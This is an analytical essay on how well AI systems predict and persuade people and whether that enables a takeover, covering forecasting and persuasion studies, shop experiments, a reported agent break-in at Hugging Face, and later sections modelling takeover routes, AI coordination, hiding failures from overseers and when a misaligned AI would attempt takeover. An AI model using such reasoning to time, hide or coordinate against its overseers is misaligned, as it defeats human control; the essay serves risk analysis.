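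Training on past experiments improves the simulations. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They trained a fairly small model on these data, then tested it on studies left out of the training. Its predicted distribution of answers was 26% closer to the real one than before the training, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's.

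*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that a realistic spread of simulated answers can still hide a mistake about what an experiment changed. In an invented example, 50% of people support a policy and a leaflet raises this to 53%. A simulation that gives 51% both with and without the leaflet is within two points of each figure, but it wrongly implies that the leaflet does nothing. This error matters more to a planner, which needs to know what difference an action makes, than to someone who only wants to describe public opinion.

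These results are all averages over groups. Individuals are harder to predict, and two large studies of "digital twins", models that imitate particular people, seem to disagree about how much harder. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted their answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced them two weeks later. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng, Toubia and colleagues built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and tested them in 19 new studies. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged only about 0.2, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the differences between people.

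The two studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. If 80% of people say yes to a question, a model that always answers yes will be right 80% of the time without using any information about individuals, but its answers won't correlate with theirs. The second study also asked about a wider range of situations, many of them unlike anything in the twins' data. Either way, a twin good enough for testing an advertisement would be a poor guide to whether a particular official will sign a form.

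In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz and colleagues make the most ambitious claim, that their model Centaur can predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in language, including situations people have not met before. They trained Centaur on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They report that it predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment, and that it also did well when they changed the story around a task or the task's structure. Their claim that it can predict behaviour in any such experiment drew criticism almost at once, partly over what exactly the model is predicting.

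In its main tests, Centaur was given each participant's earlier choices before predicting the next one, which is like watching a pinball after every bounce. New tasks in a laboratory also differ from new events in the world. Participants mostly answer alone, for a small payment, and nobody loses a job or goes to prison for a wrong choice. Experiments on isolated people also leave out how seeing what others do affects a person's response to an emergency, as with the ten commanders deciding whether to join a coup.

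### Forecasting the news

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to humans and machines, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions ranged from the price of oil to whether an American state or an EU country would restrict new data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of computing and data, and it beat systems from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

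Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that most such systems are ordinary language models inside a program that guides them through research. They read far more than a person can, and they can practice in a way people can't. Developers can clear a system's memory, give it only the news up to some past date, ask it to forecast what happened next, and repeat this with different instructions until the forecasts improve. But this practice works only for forecasting events the system doesn't influence, because rerunning the news of 2024 cannot show how people would have responded if the system had acted.

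Metaculus, the platform that runs the Cup, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. This is a stricter test, because people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best forecasters. Metaculus combines the forecasts within each team and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

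| Season | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals have won every season shown, but the last two gaps are so small that luck could easily explain them. In spring 2026, the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37, based on 99 questions. The professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. People do slightly better when compared individually. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that four of the ten did so in the summer. He also found that combining all 274 bots gave a score of −12.08, so adding more weak forecasters made the bots' combined forecast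 worse.

A second comparison found a similar result using weaker data. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and it warns that this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

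Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters of 2024 worked mostly alone, although research shows that teams do better, and they rarely updated their forecasts. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5 received prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. That looks much more like copying than judgment. Nobody had checked whether the newest systems' forecasts also followed market prices this closely.

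Copying a market is a reasonable way to forecast an election, but useless for forecasting how people will respond to a secret plan, because traders can't price something they have never heard of. Good Judgment was also reassured that Metaculus's professionals beat the bots "by a large margin", but that argument no longer holds after the last two seasons.

Some people cite profits as proof that AI systems predict well. One of the developers behind Preseen, a forecasting start-up, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, but among so many traders a few will have extraordinary luck, so it may not reflect skill. FutureSearch, another start-up, gained 6% on $100,000 in about three months, which is too short a period to tell skill from luck.

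The forecasts are also beginning to reach the people whose behaviour they predict. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane of the start-up Mantic says that some customers already trade on its forecasts, and that this probably has a small effect on markets. If many traders relied on the same systems, the forecasts would become performative, meaning that they would influence the outcomes they predict. A good record from years when few people used them would then be a poorer guide to their accuracy.

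### Persuading strangers by text

Someone who can change what people do has less need to predict it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, is the most thorough test of AI persuasion so far, covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

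| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The 56 expert debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before a second attempt, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap, but the AI still did better. Among people who had opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

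The AI won by writing more, and faster, not by understanding its listeners unusually well. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false. So a system can influence people without an accurate response map for each of them, as long as they keep reading.

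In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. However, canvassers normally work face to face, and here they had to type, so they lost any advantage they get from being there in person.

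Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Those who had talked about the charity were no more generous in a new decision about four and a half months later, whether they had talked to the AI or to a canvasser. A campaign that needed people to stay persuaded would have to keep talking to them, which would give them more chances to compare what they had been told or to stop listening. The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid, so they had less reason to end the conversation than most people who receive messages from strangers.

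### How Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has fared

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained humans at geopolitical forecasting. As of December 2026, the prediction still held, but only barely. The best bots had matched Metaculus's professional team but not beaten it. The AI's win in the Cup does not refute the prediction, because the contestants were individuals whose training varied and the questions went well beyond geopolitics.

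If trained people are already close to the limit, the bots should now level off near the professionals' scores. If the bots keep improving while the professionals don't, the limit was further away than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. Two seasons of near-equal scores are too few to tell which will happen, but they do show that the professionals' lead of 20 points a question soon after the essay appeared was not a lasting advantage.

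Hackenburg and colleagues did not test the other half of the prediction, about persuading people to act against their own interests, since giving away part of a £1 bonus costs almost nothing. Nobody has shown that an AI can talk people into serious harm to themselves more often than a skilled human fraudster can. (Researchers could hardly run that experiment ethically, so good evidence may be slow to arrive.)

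Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning looks weaker than their prediction. If trained humans were near the limit of persuasion, no AI should have moved political opinions 50% further than elite debaters did. Humans might still be near the limit when persuading people to act against their self-interest, because people may accept a stranger's argument about policy and still refuse to hand over their savings. Narayanan and Kapoor also allowed for minor human limitations such as impatience, and the AI's advantage did disappear when it wrote at human speed. But a real system would have no reason to write that slowly, so the people it talks to would still face that advantage.

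### A shop whose customers haggled

Running a business tests how well an AI system can predict and influence the same people over weeks. In spring 2025, Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic set up the trial, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, an AI safety company. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, while people filled the shelves.

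Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items, and one request for a tungsten cube led it to stock metal cubes that it sold at a loss. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were colleagues who received the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discounts, then began offering them again within days. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it agree to requests too readily.

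Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025, with newer models, better tools for tracking stock and another AI system acting as chief executive. In most weeks, the shop no longer lost money. Much of the improvement came from procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Customers still found weaknesses. One proposed a contract to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead, and the AI systems favoured it until someone mentioned that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.

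When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version in its newsroom that month, journalists did far more damage. They persuaded the system to make everything free, and when its AI chief executive restored prices, they forged documents from an invented board to overrule it. The shop lost hundreds of dollars. The journalists knew they were dealing with a machine, could try one approach after another without risk to themselves, and told one another what worked.

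These shops ran on models from 2025, which are considerably less capable than those of late 2026. They still provide evidence that a single conversation with a stranger cannot, because the people in them had time to learn how the AI behaved and ended up predicting it better than it predicted them. In the persuasion experiments, each participant met the AI briefly and usually had no reason to resist it.

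### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case of AI systems acting outside a test began during an evaluation of hacking skills at OpenAI. In July 2026, the agents being evaluated (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The date comes from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and from reports by Axios and Fortune that month.

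| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations publish their findings |

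One of those organisations was METR, which evaluates AI systems. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. It found no plan to take control of anything beyond that.

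The attack ended three days before the public heard of it and a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Taking a week to identify an attacker is slow by the standards of software. But the response lasted much longer than the attack and reached well beyond the agents involved. It interrupted the training of other models and led to an investigation by an American senator in September. The agents mostly had to overcome computer systems, so the break-in is better evidence of what they can do to machines than of how well they can predict what people will do.

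In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported a smaller case in which the outcome did depend on a person's decision. AI agents pressed a software maintainer to accept something, and he refused. One refusal doesn't show how often other maintainers would give in, and a persistent system could try many of them. But any plan that depended on him would have needed a way to proceed without his agreement.

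### Forecasting what an action will cause

A planner has to predict what will happen if it takes a particular action. AI systems have been worse at such conditional questions than at the ordinary ones that make up most forecasting tournaments. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand what a conditional question meant. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

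A planner needs to know what an action would cause, and even a correct conditional forecast may not show that. Companies that call in outside investigators are more likely to collapse than other companies, but mainly because they were already in trouble. A forecaster could predict that pattern correctly without knowing whether calling in investigators makes a collapse more likely. Researchers normally learn what an action causes by trying it on some people and not on others, and the experiments whose results language models now predict so well were done this way.

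An institution's response to something unprecedented is even harder to forecast. No published result shows an AI system predicting how a whole company, ministry or army will respond to an action the system has not yet taken or rehearsed.

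## Which class an AI takeover falls into

Asking whether a plan deals with physics or with people does not sort the cases very well. Mars Observer obeyed well-known laws and still failed, while the American licence auctions dealt with companies looking for any advantage and worked the first time. Four questions about a plan do more to explain such results:

1. Has anyone tested its parts?
2. Does the planner know the response map, meaning how people will react to each action?
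3. Does the plan have to meet a fixed requirement, or only a *relative standard*, which means doing better than an opponent?
4. Can the planner recover from failures along the way?

| Plan | Tested parts | Response map | Standard | Recoverable failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb telescope | Yes | Nothing reacted | Fixed | A few | Worked |
| American licence auctions | Yes | Partly known | Fixed | Many | Worked |
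| German attack of 1940 | Some | Roughly known | Relative | Few | Worked |
| Long-Term Capital Management | Yes | Unknown | Fixed | Few | Failed |
| Moscow coup of 1991 | Few | Unknown | Relative | Few | Failed |

These answers are rough. The four questions came from these same cases, so the good fit is not evidence that they are the right ones. But the table shows how strength on one question can make up for weakness on another. The auction designers could not predict every bid, but they could change the rules before the next sale. The Germans had only a rough idea of what the French would do, but they could make many mistakes and still win. Long-Term Capital Management, by contrast, didn't know how other traders would respond and had to stay solvent whatever they did.

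An AI system might try to take over by inventing new technology, by working through institutions or by gaining power gradually. A real attempt would probably combine these routes, but this section considers them separately because each does well on different questions.

### New technology and the limits of calculation

An AI system that relied on new machines or materials would have fewer people to predict. It could read the laws of physics in any encyclopedia, but it could not calculate everything else from them. Astronomers can predict eclipses from these laws because they have only a few large bodies to follow. Chemistry and biology obey equally exact laws, but the calculations are far larger.

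The behaviour of ordinary matter depends mostly on its electrons, which obey the Schrödinger equation. Each electron affects all the others, so physicists cannot solve the equation for one electron at a time. If they divide space into a grid with *K* points in each direction, they need about *K*³ᴺ numbers to describe the state of *N* electrons. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of salt, have 28 electrons between them. With ten grid points in each direction, describing them takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

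Physicists therefore use approximations. One common method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of electrons, and a more accurate one takes time proportional to the fourth power. If the fast method needs a minute for 100 electrons on a large computer, the times might grow like this:

| Electrons | Fast method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
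| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The accurate method's computing time grows as the fourth power of the number of electrons, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only 5.6 times as many electrons in the same time.

Even with the accurate method, physicists miscalculated the band gap by about 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. The band gap is a property of crystals that determines, among other things, the colour of an LED. Those calculations assumed perfect crystals, but real crystals contain impurities that nobody can include without measuring them first.

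Researchers often use such calculations to shorten a list of candidate materials, then make the best few and test them. A more capable system could shorten the list further and need fewer experiments. To need no experiments, it would have to predict correctly every important property of a material nobody had made. Long calculations also make a secret project easier to discover. If a system spent half its computing power on private research, its owners might investigate why it had become so slow, or replace it.

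A cleverer system might find better approximations. For example, in 2020 the AI program AlphaFold predicted the folded shapes of many proteins, which laboratories had often needed months to work out. Nobody has proved that similar shortcuts are impossible elsewhere. However, AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over several decades. A system designing something very unlike existing materials would have no such collection to learn from. It would also have to predict how the parts worked together, which is harder than predicting the shape of one part.

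Manufacturing adds delays. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and equip. Some of that time went to budgets and politics, so these projects don't show how fast a better engineer could work. People who have built something before are much quicker the second time, and a very capable system might start with some of that advantage. But it would still need factories, materials and people to deliver those materials.

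A defender of the takeover view can also point out that only one technology has to work. Suppose there are ten candidates, each with a 10% chance of working without experiments. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But this assumes the ten are independent, and they might all fail for the same reason, such as a poor approximation for large molecules. The system would also have to identify which of the ten would work before trying any of them.

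People would react once the technology was in use, even if they had known nothing about it beforehand. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes a study by Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They concluded that it would be extremely difficult, but not impossible, for an AI to kill everyone. People are adaptable, numerous and spread across the planet, and communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. The AI would also have to keep itself running without human support.

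Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI that had already taken control could take its time killing the survivors. That is a fair reply about extinction, but it does less to show how an AI would gain control, because during the attempt it would still depend on power stations, spare parts and the technicians who maintain them. An attack that frightened those technicians away could harm the AI as much as a counter-attack.

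This route therefore has a fixed requirement, which is that the technology has to work. The system could recover from failed experiments if nobody understood their purpose, but the first full use would be much harder to repeat.

### What a system could learn from ordinary work

A system that worked through a company or a ministry would depend much more on the response map. If it handled a ministry's correspondence, it would learn who checks whose work, which requests officials question and how long they take to notice a mistake. It would learn all this by doing its ordinary work, without a rehearsal that anyone could notice.

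The way developers train an AI system could help it learn from the results of its proposals. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explains that when people can't follow a system's reasoning, they are more likely to judge the system by results. They carry out what it proposes, decide how much they like the outcome, and adjust the system to propose more actions of the kind they liked.

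Christiano gives an example of the consequences in his essay *What failure looks like*. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work, without understanding why. Trial and error can't help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because the answer takes too long to appear and is hard to measure. A system trained on results may therefore learn how people respond much faster than it learns what they would want after thinking about it.

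Developers can partly control how much their AI systems learn about the people who supervise them. A language model doesn't normally change while people are using it. It learns from their conversations only if its developer later trains it on them or if it can keep notes. A company could therefore limit this learning, but it would lose information that could improve its product.

A system would also learn mostly about how people behave on ordinary days, and Lucas's argument about economic policy suggests that this knowledge may not carry over to a crisis. A system in use during a strike, a long power cut or an attack by human hackers would see who took charge and which rules people stopped following. But it would not see how people respond when they suspect the system itself, and a takeover plan would depend heavily on that response.

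The other questions favour the attacker more. Long experience on the job would test many parts of the plan, and the standard is partly relative, since the system would only have to stay ahead of its supervisors. It could also recover from many failures. People will usually treat a strange memo from an assistant as an ordinary error. They may suspect something worse after the third or fourth, so the system would have fewer chances than the reaction to the first memo might suggest.

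### Gaining power a little at a time

An AI system that gained influence over years could make a small change, see how people reacted and then choose the next one. It would therefore need feedback more than the ability to predict people's reactions.

Several AI systems could gain influence at the same time, even if none became strong enough to take over alone. Some writers on AI risk therefore distinguish four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

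| Kind | What it means | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI system could take over without help from other AI systems | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any one system |
| Coordination | A group of systems could take over together, and is able to coordinate | Rely less on AI systems as guards, or stop them coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if several systems sought power within a short period, even separately | Make sure people could recover from several failures at once |
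| Long-term correlation | The same would happen if they sought power separately over a long period | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Protecting against a unilateral advantage may create a coordination advantage. If people can restrain one powerful AI system only by using other powerful systems, the group may be strong enough to take over. The systems would still need a way to coordinate, and people could try to cut off any channel they weren't monitoring. That may be difficult, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to exchange messages even though they were supposed to be isolated.

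Cutting off communication between AI systems would not prevent a correlated failure. For example, a war might weaken human control in many places and give unconnected systems the same opportunity in the same week. If the failures came months apart, people would have time to deal with one before the next began.

Christiano thinks the most likely route to catastrophe begins after AI systems have spread throughout the economy. In his account, they run factories and investment firms, write most computer code and do most of the policing of other AI systems. A single misbehaving system is then not much of a problem, because the others will stop or report it. The danger is that many of them share a hidden fault and all begin to misbehave once a takeover becomes possible.

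Christiano compares an AI takeover to a revolt or a coup. AI systems all behave as long as each expects the others to crush a rebellion, but they may all rebel if each expects the others to join. A war could tip them into rebellion, and so could a few systems misbehaving openly, since each new rebel would make success look more likely to the rest. Christiano calls his conclusions speculative and puts their probability in the tens of percent.

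An AI rebellion might also fail the way a coup can. Like the ten commanders deciding whether to join a coup, each system would have to predict what the others would do, and one that wrongly expected them to join would rebel alone. Copies of the same model might find this easier, because each could use its own choice to predict the others'. Systems built by competing companies would have less information about one another. A gradual route can therefore end in a sudden step that nobody has rehearsed, and the response map for that step would have to include the other AI systems.

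*Takeover Not Required*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay whose author doesn't claim to speak for the whole institute, argues that AI systems will get into this position because people will willingly give them control. In its example, two investment firms have equally good AI systems that trade better than people do. One firm employs a team to understand every recommendation before acting on it. The other follows the recommendations at once, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day, and earns much more money.

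The essay adds that switching off each new generation of AI would do more harm than switching off the last. If AI helps a hospital save 200 lives a week instead of 100, going back to the old methods would mean letting 100 more patients die every week. People also find it hard to agree to shut down anything they rely on. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. After complaints about the cost and the danger, it settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

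The example of the two firms assumes that the AI is already reliable. If it sometimes made ruinous trades, the firm that checked them might do better, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep checking for reasons like this. The Edison story is also weak evidence about emergencies. In the spring of 2020, many governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks to slow covid. But most accepted that the virus was dangerous, whereas according to the essay, experts would still disagree about an advanced AI system when people needed to act.

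*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a version of AI takeover in which no AI system has to seek power. People's share of income from work falls towards zero as AI systems take over more jobs and make more of the economy's decisions. People might still live comfortably on investments or government payments, and the usual economic statistics might look excellent. But people would lose the ability to direct the economy towards what they wanted.

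If AIs gained control without anyone carrying out a plan, the poor record of untested plans would not be reassuring. But such a change may not count as a takeover, which by definition happens against human wishes. People might agree to every step, though, and still object to the result.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The assumption matters because a gradual change gives people years to interrupt it. Of the three routes, this one does best on the four questions. The systems' daily work tests the parts and fills in the response map, and the systems only have to do better than the people and products they replace. They can also recover from most failures, but for much of the time people can too.

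### What a second chance is worth

Suppose a plan has ten steps and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others. All ten will work 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the planner can retry each failed step once, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time. The chance that the whole plan works rises to 90% (0.99¹⁰).

Now suppose that people notice half of all first failures and end the plan whenever they do. A step can work at once, with probability 0.9. It can also fail without anyone noticing and then work on the second try, with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.045. Each step therefore works 94.5% of the time, and all ten work 57% of the time. In general, if a step works with probability *p*, and people stop the plan after a first failure with probability *d*, the chance of getting through the step is

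*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*p*

The table gives the chance of getting through ten such steps.

| First failures that end the plan | Steps that work 90% of the time | Steps that work 95% of the time | Steps that work 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 98% | Over 99% |
| Half | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| All | 35% | 60% | 90% |

If every failure ended the plan, a planner that halved its failure rate from 10% to 5% per step would raise its chance of completing ten steps from 35% to 60%. A planner that still failed 10% of the time, but hid half of its failures and got a second try at those steps, would raise its chance to 57%. Detection therefore matters about as much as foresight here. It matters less against a planner whose steps work 99% of the time, which would usually complete all ten on the first try. But even that planner would complete a 100-step plan only 37% of the time if every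 failure ended the attempt.

To end a plan, people have to notice a failure and act on it. If they notice 80% of failures but respond effectively to only 60% of those, they stop the plan after 48% of failures. Better monitoring raises only the share of failures they notice. *Takeover Not Required* is mainly about how effectively they respond, because it predicts that people will notice the danger and then argue about it.

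The calculation leaves out how people change their behavior after a failure they don't fully understand. A bank that sees a strange payment may tighten its checks without suspecting a takeover, which would make a second try less likely to work than the first. The 90% and 57% figures are therefore probably too high for steps that depend on people.

### Waiting, refraining or gambling

An AI that was unsure whether a takeover would succeed would have to decide whether to attempt one. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that compares what it would lose by confronting people with what it would gain by no longer risking shutdown. For simplicity, the paper assumes that a confrontation always succeeds. If a confrontation could fail, the AI would also have to consider whether its chances would be better later.

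Waiting is also risky, because developers may retrain the system to have different goals or replace it with a newer one, and a rival may act first. *Scheming AIs* (2023) explains that behaving well now in order to gain power later works only if the AI's goals survive until an opportunity comes, the attempt succeeds, and the AI gains enough power to make the effort worthwhile. A model at a second-tier company might expect a general AI uprising in a few years but doubt that it would gain much from it.

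Suppose a system cares only about taking over, and its chance of success starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points a year. It should wait another year if next year's chance of success, multiplied by the probability that it will still be there to try, is higher than this year's chance. How long it waits depends heavily on how often developers replace their systems.

| Chance of replacement each year | Chance of success when the system tries |
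|---|---|
| 5% | About 100% |
| 20% | 40–50% |
| 50% | 10–20% |

A system that expected to last would wait until it was almost certain to win, and people might see no warning before then. One that expected its developers to replace it soon would attempt a takeover even at poor odds. Replacing systems often might therefore lead to earlier and weaker attempts, but it would also increase the number of systems that could try.

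The system might also choose not to attempt a takeover. It could get some of what it wanted through ordinary work, or by telling its developers that its aims differed from theirs and trying to bargain. If it valued that outcome at 70% of a successful takeover, and expected to get nothing from a failed one, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success was above 70%. This is a reason for developers to let such a system get some of what it wants if it doesn't attempt a takeover.

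A real system might still weigh the odds badly. Present systems would be badly mistaken if they expected a takeover to succeed. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown.

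### The first system to try

If many systems are waiting for a good moment, the most overconfident one is likely to act first. Suppose each needs ten years to prepare, and their estimates of this time are right on average but have a standard deviation of two years. The lowest estimate would average 8.3 years with three systems, 6.9 with ten, and 3.5 with a thousand. The first to act would then be badly unprepared, and its failure would alert people while the others were still preparing.

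This depends on the systems making different mistakes. A thousand copies of one model might all make nearly the same estimate, and then the least careful of them would give little warning. It also depends on progress being slow enough for a weak system to attempt a takeover before a much stronger one exists.

After a failed attempt, people would be on guard and would agree more easily on expensive precautions, because the danger would no longer be hypothetical. This would raise *d* in the retry calculation for every later plan. But a clumsy enough attempt might have the opposite effect, if people found it funny and concluded that AI systems were bad at takeovers.

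Developers would also be tempted to train their other systems not to do what the failed one had done. Christiano warns that this might teach a system not to misbehave, or to misbehave only when people would be unable to correct it. Either lesson would make it behave well during training, and he doesn't know which one it would learn. In *What failure looks like* he adds that if developers become good at stopping small failures, people may never see a medium-sized one, which might have been the only thing alarming enough to make them act.
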